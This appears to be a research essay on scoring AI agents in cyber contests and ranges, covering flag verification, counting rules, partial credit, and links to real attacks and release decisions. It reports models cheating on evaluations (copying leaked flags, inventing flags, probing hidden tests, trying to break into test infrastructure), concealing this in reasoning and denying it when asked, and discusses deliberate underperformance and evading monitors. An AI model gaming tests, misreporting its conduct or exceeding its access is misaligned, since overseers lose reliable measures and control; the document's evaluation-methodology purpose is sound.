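An earlier search of old test logs at the US centre CAISI found much less cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) reported that models had found a Cybench solution online and succeeded with it in at least 0.3% of attempts. In Milner and colleagues' study, 31% of the flags recovered on Cybench had no support, or roughly 11% of all attempts, since agents recovered a flag in only about 36% of them. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the two groups counted different things. The 0.3% covers only solutions found online, while the other figure consists mostly of exposed flags. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally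 left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read.

Organisers have to check each win, because deleting the bad challenges would not solve the problem. Of the 196 challenges on which at least one model recovered a flag, 40% had some wins with a visible attack and some without, and only five exposed the flag to all six models.

### When the target is broken

Milner and colleagues describe two of the false wins in detail. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to connect to its target, found the competition organisers' solution online and copied the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it had to analyse. It said the challenge was well known and supplied the flag from its reasoning.

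AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the same thing happening on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage and leaked nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face also grew out of attempts to fool a scorer, many of them on tasks that no model had solved. A simple check that the target responds before and during a match would therefore remove one cause of cheating as well as one cause of wrong scores.

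### Sorting the wins

Programs can settle many cases before anyone reads a transcript, at much lower cost. For a match, a reasonable order is:

1. Before the first match, write down each way of getting a flag and how it will count.
2. Run automatic checks on every capture.
3. Have at least two AI reviewers read the transcripts of the captures.
4. Give human experts every case on which the reviewers disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.

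The most useful automatic check is to generate a new random flag for every player and round, so that a flag from an old solution will not match. The organisers can also search traffic records for the moment when the flag left the opponent's service, and confirm that the service and the referee were working normally. They can then repeat the attack on fresh copies of the vulnerable and the repaired service. If it works only on the vulnerable copy, the attacker probably used the planted flaw, but if it works on both, the attacker found another way in. CyberArena already builds both versions of every challenge, so this check should add little work.

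Random flags don't prevent a model from using an attack it remembers. If GPT-5.6 Sol already knew the flaw it exploited after 42 seconds in CyberArena, its capture would still pass all these checks. An evaluator could estimate how much memory helps by comparing results on published flaws with results on unpublished flaws of similar difficulty.

Searching the logs for suspicious commands cannot replace reading them. Milner and colleagues built a simple keyword detector, which flagged 28.2% of the wins with a visible attack and 29.0% of the unsupported wins. The same command can be careful analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent already knew.

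CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that report too many cases, because people can remove false alarms but will never see a case the reviewer missed. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Their disagreements often pointed to an unclear rule.

Asking the contestant how it won is much less reliable. AISI used an AI monitor to search the reasoning and actions of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for rule-breaking. It found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more. The older GPT-5.4, for example, tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, slightly more often than Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit the attempts and described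 them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that no undetected cheating has inflated those results, to the best of its knowledge. This is reassuring about crude cheating, but it is weaker evidence that no model cheated in a way that looks like ordinary work.

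The experts' sample should include wins that the reviewers approved, because a sample of only suspicious cases cannot show what the reviewers overlooked. Suppose the reviewers approve 900 wins, and the experts check 100 of these at random and reject two. The best estimate is that 18 of the 900 are bad, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 63. If a ranking depends on a few wins, the experts should check them all.

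### Deciding what counts

Evaluators should choose the counting rule before they see the results, since otherwise they may favour the rule that makes the table look right. The following would suit a match meant to measure attack skill:

| How the attacker got the flag | Does it count? | What the organisers do next |
|---|---|---|
| It used the planted flaw | Yes | Nothing |
| It found another flaw in the opponent's service | Yes, in a separate column | Add the flaw to the challenge's records |
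| The opponent's own mistake exposed the flag | Yes, in a separate column | Record it as a failure of defence |
| The organisers left the flag in the open | No | Fix the challenge and replay the match |
| It remembered or looked up the flag | No | Replace the flag and replay the match |
| It tampered with the referee | No | Record an out-of-scope action |
| The platform failed | No | Replay the match |

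A win through an unplanned flaw deserves credit because a real intruder would use that flaw too. In a test of one specific skill, however, the same win may have to count as a failure. On CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a specified flaw to produce a certain effect, such as making a server stop responding. Some models instead flooded the server with data until it stopped. Hamin and Edelman put such false wins at 4.8% or more of attempts. CAISI now tells models that this will count as a failure.

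Some cases are hard to classify even with a rule. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which Sol had to escape from a sandbox. Sol read the sandbox software's public source code and noticed a fix the developers had made 55 minutes before the run began. It guessed that the fix was for a security problem, built an attack on the unfixed version and had the flag five hours after the fix appeared. The fixed software came out four days later.

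Sol learned from the fix where to look, so this was not an independent discovery. But it had no finished attack to copy, and a real attacker could also have worked from the fix during those four days. The win is good evidence of skill at turning a fix into an attack, but including it in a count of flaws that a model found unaided would be misleading.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of the same model shows how much the counting rule can matter. METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model spends running.

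METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks instead of matches, but the scoring problem is the same. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. On another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

| How METR treats a cheated attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
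|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three rules are easier to compare for a plain success rate. If an agent makes N attempts, of which S are honest successes and C are successful cheats, then

- cheats count as failures: S / N
- cheats are left out: S / (N − C)
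- cheats count as successes: (S + C) / N

With 100 attempts, 40 honest successes and 30 cheats, the rates are 40%, 57% and 70%.

Counting cheats as failures shows how often the agent solves a task within the rules. This can understate its ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Counting cheats as successes can overstate its ability, because the agent may have been unable to solve the task any other way.

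Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on these tasks as on the others. But it probably cheats more when it is stuck, so the remaining tasks are probably easier. In METR's test, this rule also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

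METR does not consider any of the three values robust. The first depends heavily on which attempts METR recognises as cheating and on counting all of them as failures. The second has a very wide interval, and the third is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The wording of the prompt may also affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have given the same model a different value.

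METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI than on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Contest organisers can avoid part of this problem by publishing S, C and N, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. They can also close the loophole and repeat the cheated attempts, so that they have data on those tasks instead of an assumption.

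### Credit for partial progress

Even when every capture is genuine, flags record only complete successes. In the Hack The Box matches, attackers got into 13 machines but took a flag from only six. In a table of flags, the other seven attackers would look the same as those that never got in. Partial credit can show such differences.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a set of ten static challenges. Each challenge is divided into checkpoints based on a published solution, such as finding a password, getting a first foothold and gaining administrator control. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it completes. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so flags alone could not have shown which models were better. With checkpoints, the ten models in the main experiment scored between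 5% and 35%. The experiment excluded expensive models, and the highest scorer, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is well behind the current leaders, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

Scoring the checkpoints takes judgement. In DeepRed, one language model summarises the log and another marks the checkpoints. The researchers compared the marks with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78. The best pair of models reached 0.72, but every combination in which Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summary scored below zero. A poor summary can leave out evidence that the marking model needs. The 0.72 slightly overstates agreement because it is the best result from 12 combinations.

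A more basic problem with checkpoint scores is that an agent that finds a shorter route than the published one will miss some checkpoints, even though it may be the better attacker. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no such cases in their manual review, but they recommend separate checkpoints for each route. That requires knowing the routes in advance, which is difficult in a match where the opponent keeps changing the service.

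The checkpoints also have equal weight. An agent that completes the first third of every challenge gets about 33%, and so does one that fully solves a third of them and gets nowhere on the rest. The second agent is much more dangerous, so organisers should report partial credit and the number of flags separately.

FrontierCyber cannot use a published solution because its targets are real products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes planting markers instead. For example, a web browser on a phone should not be able to detect which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. This counts as partial progress even if the model never reaches the flag.

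A marker has an advantage over checkpoints because it works for any route that passes it, including one nobody expected. But it misses any progress the agent makes where there is no marker. The organisers also have to rule out ordinary leaks, such as a setup file that contains the app's name. Experts therefore interpret the unclear cases, with help from an AI scorer that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades. This is sensible, but another laboratory might grade the same run differently.

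Failures on FrontierCyber are particularly hard to interpret. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%, using the best-performing harness. Nobody knows how many of the other 178 can be solved at all, because Irregular estimates the difficulty in advance and adjusts it after seeing what models achieve. The score is useful for comparing models tested at the same time, but it doesn't show how close Sol came to the highest achievable score, which is unknown.

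### Models that hold back

A model can also underperform on purpose. Cheating often leaves a trace, such as a request to the wrong machine, but if an agent deliberately ignores a flaw, its log may look as though it simply missed it.

A model must recognise tests to hold back only in them. Hacking contests are easy to recognise because few real jobs involve finding a secret string in a special format. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but that alone does not show that Sol held back. The cheating suggests that it did not, because an agent that breaks the rules to pass a test is evidently trying to pass it. However, a model could try hard on ordinary programming tasks and still hold back where success would reveal a dangerous skill.

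Checkpoints can help evaluators see where an agent stops. If it repeatedly reaches the vulnerable part of a program but doesn't test it, the experts should look more closely. A developer could also train a copy of the model on a few successful runs. If the copy's score then rises by more than so little training could plausibly explain, the model probably had the skill already.

Another approach is to vary how much the task looks like a test. The evaluator would present the same sealed network to the agent as a contest in some runs and as a routine security check for a fictional company in others. If the true success rates are 60% in the routine version and 50% in the contest, the evaluator needs about 390 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear difference could come from the wording rather than deliberate restraint. If the agent recognises both versions as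 tests, or holds back in both, the comparison will not reveal any restraint.

Reading the model's reasoning may catch deliberate failure if the model is careless. But AISI's models often broke rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, so there is little reason to expect a model to mention a plan to fail on purpose.

METR raises a similar problem about good behaviour. It found Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The same access would help evaluators recognise misleadingly low scores. If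 a model regularly finds serious flaws in the developer's own code but misses similar ones in a contest, its contest score probably understates its ability.

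## What a contest result says about real attacks

If the organisers have checked every capture and found no cheating, they know that one agent beat one opponent on particular machines. Concluding that the model will cause serious harm takes four more steps, and each needs evidence that the match did not provide.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This agent beat this opponent here | Verified captures, enough matches and a record of the conditions |
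| It has the skill in general | Similar results on different networks and on flaws it could not have seen in training |
| It could breach a defended organisation | Realistic targets, a start from outside, and staff who notice and respond |
| Someone will use it that way | People with a motive who can get the model, get past its safeguards and profit from the attack |
| Serious harm follows | Damage that the victims cannot quickly contain and that would not have happened without the model |

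An agent that breaches only one company in 50 is still dangerous if somebody can cheaply aim it at thousands. Losing contest matches does not rule out danger either, since the agent may still help a criminal who corrects its mistakes.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy is a very large static challenge, because no agent or person defended the network during the runs. But it resembles a company's network much more than the single services in most matches do, so it is a good case for judging how well a win generalizes to real attacks.

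The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security design. The simulated company has three separate Windows networks, for office work, management and research. Protective software runs on the machines, and administrators have a dedicated workstation. The agent starts with a network connection but no login for any of these networks. It wins by recovering the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network. AISI told the agents this goal but gave them no hints.

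| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest win took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

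If the runs are independent, 12 wins in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least about 78% on this range, at the usual 95% confidence level. But all 12 took place on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of the success rate against companies in general.

How the agents won is better evidence of a general skill. AISI had planted no route to the goal, so the agents had to find one. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on any of its earlier ranges.

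Help Net Security reports that AISI lists many differences between the range and a live network. These differences do not all bias the result in the same direction.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards | Overstates what the public product would do |
| Nobody, human or AI, responded to the attack | Makes the attack easier |
| The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than an up-to-date network, though many real ones are further behind |
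| One Windows protection for login details was off, because it did not work well in the simulation | Makes the attack easier |
| A router mistake exposed internal services | Lets the agent skip the first stage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, users or forgotten old systems | Unclear, since there is less to search but also less to exploit |
| No person steered the agent | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with it |

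The router mistake matters most for the claim about breaching a defended organisation. AISI says the mistake put the models in "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. The runs therefore do not show whether either Astra model could have entered the network from outside. If Sol ran on the same set-up, the mistake cannot explain why Sol failed while the newer models succeeded. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation and test agents from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

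The lack of a response team on Zero Energy is at least as important, because the agents could set off any number of alarms without anyone responding. Fifteen hours would give an alert team plenty of time to act, and in some of the matches with live defenders the attacker captured nothing.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up in capability, but said it did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. One of his reasons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, was that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

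Haigh's reading is reasonable. The limits follow from the test, but the warning also draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations protect themselves. Without that knowledge, a reader could not use the 12 wins to estimate what share of companies is at risk.

### The Last Ones

Results on AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, support a much narrower claim, because the range is a small, weakly defended network with a planted chain of 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, with 2 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 60% for Mythos Preview and 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5, so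 the results do not show which model is better.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

In the five months between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the leading models went from sometimes completing a planted route to finding their own route through stronger controls every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

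However, the progress is in hardening, not detection. In the spring, AISI said it wanted to add protective software and live incident response to its ranges. Zero Energy has the software but nobody responding to incidents, so the question about security teams is as open as it was in April.

### How contests overstate the danger

In most contests the agent knows that a solution exists, because somebody put it there. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, the agent has no such assurance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved and solved none in the top category. These results show that the perfect score on Zero Energy, taken alone, could give too high an estimate of capability against real targets. They don't prove that Astra's capability is low, since it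 found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

Results from real attacks also look much less impressive than those from ranges. ARTEX is an open-source framework that connects language models to hacking tools and lets them plan an attack. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. On 13 November the FBI warned that several groups had been using it in attacks since at least August. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two campaigns:

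| Campaign | Targets | Known compromises | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4.5% |
| Attack through the backup provider ConnectWise | Over 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | About 7% |

Readers can easily miss the difference between the two columns of counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack "enabled access" to the 2,250 environments, which sounds as if the attackers got into all of them.

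The shares are not directly comparable with the 100% on Zero Energy, because most ARTEX users run cheap DeepSeek models, investigators have probably missed some victims, and the attackers faced real defences. Still, the contrast shows that a success rate from a range can be a very poor forecast for a randomly chosen company.

A low success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and 4.5% of attempts succeed, a breach costs about $3,700 in model use on average, which many criminals could afford.

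### Bug hunting on live systems

Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, are closer to real attacks than practice ranges are, because the targets are real and nobody planted the flaws. XBOW, an automated hacking tool, topped the US leaderboard of the bounty platform HackerOne with 285 reported flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. In the third quarter of 2026, the Israeli company Tenzai came first on HackerOne's leaderboard using Zhipu's open model GLM 5.2, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Tenzai searched systems belonging to government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines, according to Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*.

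Tenzai had earlier announced that its agent ranked in the top 1% on six CTF platforms. One company's success in both settings is weak evidence that the skill transfers. The CTF rankings come from the company's own press release, and its engineers and harness may account for much of the success.

Bug hunting also covers only part of an attack. A hunter has to show that a flaw exists, but need not move through the network, steal anything or stay hidden. Leaderboards rank agents by the number and value of their valid reports, and don't show how many systems an agent searched without finding a flaw. The reports also need outside checking. XBOW confirms its findings with conventional programs because its lead researcher does not trust language models to judge whether a flaw is real.

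AISI tried a more controlled version of the same idea in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which its engineers let models search the organisation's own live cloud platform for errors. Such tests could give evaluators realistic targets and a known total against which to count successes, if the owner agrees and someone watches the agent.

### How contests understate the danger

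Small token budgets are the simplest cause of underestimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast cyber skill was growing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

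Contests between autonomous agents also leave out the people who would direct a real attack. At an event in November 2025, Hack The Box compared teams that used AI with teams that did not. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster, but only one team, a human one, finished all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32.

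These figures suggest that AI helps teams more with speed than with the hardest work. They are less useful for estimating what a person adds to an agent, because no agents worked alone at the event. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so some of the advantage may come from stronger teams choosing it. At a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, yet a skilled researcher used it to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 69% of websites whose server language is identifiable. Sol's results on the range understated the danger it posed when used by an expert.

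In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, people stepped in at a few decision points, and the group got into a small number of the targets. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details. Earlier that year, Claude had solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. The versions of Claude may have differed, and the account comes from the company whose product the attackers used. But the campaign shows that attackers do not need a model that can win an elite contest, because they can choose easy targets and move on from failed attempts.

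According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. Zero Energy had no such systems, so in that respect it was harder to attack than many real networks.

### Why attackers may not use what works

The PHP flaws are also the best recent evidence that attackers do less than they could. After the flaws were disclosed in October 2026, political leaders including Japan's prime minister urged people to install the patch. The security company Hacktron found a lot of scanning and attempted attacks in the following days. One researcher recorded successful attacks on decoy servers, but by 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation.

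Hacktron suggests that many possible attacks are not worth the trouble, because stolen data is hard to turn into money and crime can lead to prison. It also suggests that attackers would have to adapt their exploit separately to each kind of server, which is difficult, and that the models that can do this work are mostly behind access controls.

Hacktron tested the second explanation on an isolated server by giving five models a working attack for one set-up and asking them to adapt it to another.

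| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Captured the flag | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Captured the flag | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Failed | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |

Each model had only one run, so the table is suggestive at best, but it fits other evidence. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3, which nobody has independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). This difference would also explain how Tenzai could win a bug-hunting contest with an open model while Hacktron's open models failed.

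A league table can hide large differences between models on longer tasks. In CyberArena, GLM-5.3 came third and, without an opponent, solved the same 30 challenges as Sol. An agent can exploit the flaws in those challenges within minutes. On a task that takes a leading model hours, their results differed widely.

Access controls probably delay attackers more than they stop them. ARTEX can connect to Claude, GPT and open models, and an attacker used it together with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skill during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. This is plausible. Earlier in 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, but it warned that this finding could not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

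A badly run contest can also mislead people about such a flaw. Someone offered a Bitcoin key to anyone who could break into a server with the vulnerable PHP version, and many people took the challenge as proof that the danger was exaggerated. But the server never ran the vulnerable code for about the first ten hours. After the organiser fixed this, other players kept crashing the server. Mythos had a complete attack working on a near-identical copy in under two hours, but Hacktron could not get the attack through to the overloaded server.

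### From an attack to serious harm

AI-assisted attacks have already done damage. The attack on the South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records in those attacks, mostly with ARTEX.

Attributing harm to a model requires asking what the attackers would have done without it. The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026) describes an intrusion in June 2026. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the network with a noisy script that a language model had apparently written, and copied data. Huntress, the security company that investigated, found that AI had sped up a method criminals had used for years. The same attacker might have succeeded with an older script.

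AI may do more harm through volume than through skill. In an invented example, a gang attacks 50 companies a month by hand and breaches 4% of them, or two. With AI agents it attacks 500 and breaches 3%, or 15. The success rate is lower, but there are more than seven times as many victims. A contest measures only the success rate, so its result would not reflect the larger number of attacks.

The harm a breach causes depends on the victim. Shortly before AISI published the Zero Energy results, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut off many of its online services. Millions of benefit claimants still lacked access on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Press reports described the attack as AI-assisted, but the government had not said who was behind it. Without knowing what the AI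 contributed, we can't tell whether the attackers could have succeeded with a less capable model or none at all.

### How results enter a release decision

Developers must decide whether to release a model before they have evidence from real use. OpenAI makes this decision using its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and the protections that go with each. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A model also reaches this threshold if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

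OpenAI had rated Sol as High, one level below. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it made the designation. It pointed to several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
| A newer set of 20 serious flaws, disclosed more recently | The same skill with less risk of memorised answers | All 20 are in one program |
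| Two unknown flaws that Astra found and used during that test | Finding flaws as well as exploiting them | Two cases cannot give a success rate |
| Expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system | Building a full attack on well-protected software | The experts' contribution is unclear |

The perfect score is the weakest of these. ExploitBench tests attacks on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Socket points out that the agent receives the flaw, the patch and debugging tools, and that the score combines five attempts per flaw. The score therefore does not measure whether Astra could find its own way into a browser. Brumley, who helped present the benchmark for the security company Bugcrowd, warned against extending its first results to other kinds of software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability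 Exploits, Says New Benchmark*.

OpenAI built the newer set to reduce the risk of memorised answers, and reports that Astra succeeded on it much more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens. Together with the expert-led tests, this is good evidence of a general skill at attacking browsers. Whether it amounts to "many" critical systems is a judgement, especially since Astra left most of Irregular's harder challenges unsolved. Choosing the stricter label was still sensible, because a label that is too strict restricts some customers unnecessarily, while one that is too lenient could put an unusually capable attack tool in public hands.

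None of this evidence came from a match between agents. A league position would have been a poor basis for the decision, since Sol won CyberArena while rated High.

Zero Energy is most relevant to the framework's second route, since the agents received only a goal and had to find their own way through a hardened network. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But it published the finding about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's public release, so outsiders could not use it to question the release beforehand.

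The designation required stronger safeguards rather than stopping the release, which is how the likelihood of misuse entered the decision. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6.2 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for Sol. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra and that the public version had stricter protections. This is a fair reply to the claim that any customer could repeat the attack, but paired runs with the safeguards on and off would be better evidence of that protection than a refusal rate.

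### What a report should state

A reader can judge a contest result, and decide how many of the steps it supports, only if the report states:

- **The player:** the exact model version, its harness, which safeguards were on, and whether the public can get the same version.
- **The budget:** the limits on time, tokens and money, the number of attempts, and whether results were still improving at the limit.
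- **The target:** how many different networks or services the test used, who planted the flaws, whether solutions were public, how old the patches were, and which protections were off.
- **The start:** what access, passwords and information the agent had, including any it got through a mistake in the set-up.
- **The defence:** who or what responded to the attack, and how the same attacker did with no defender.
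- **Human help:** every hint, plan or correction from a person.
- **The count:** runs started, completed and excluded, with reasons, the uncertainty in each rate, and the rule for deciding which wins count.
- **Conduct:** out-of-scope actions, the opportunities for them, and any failure of containment.
- **Interests:** who paid for the test, who sells a product that it favours, and who could change or block the report.
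- **The claim:** the last of the five steps that the evaluators think they have reached, and their evidence for each one before it.
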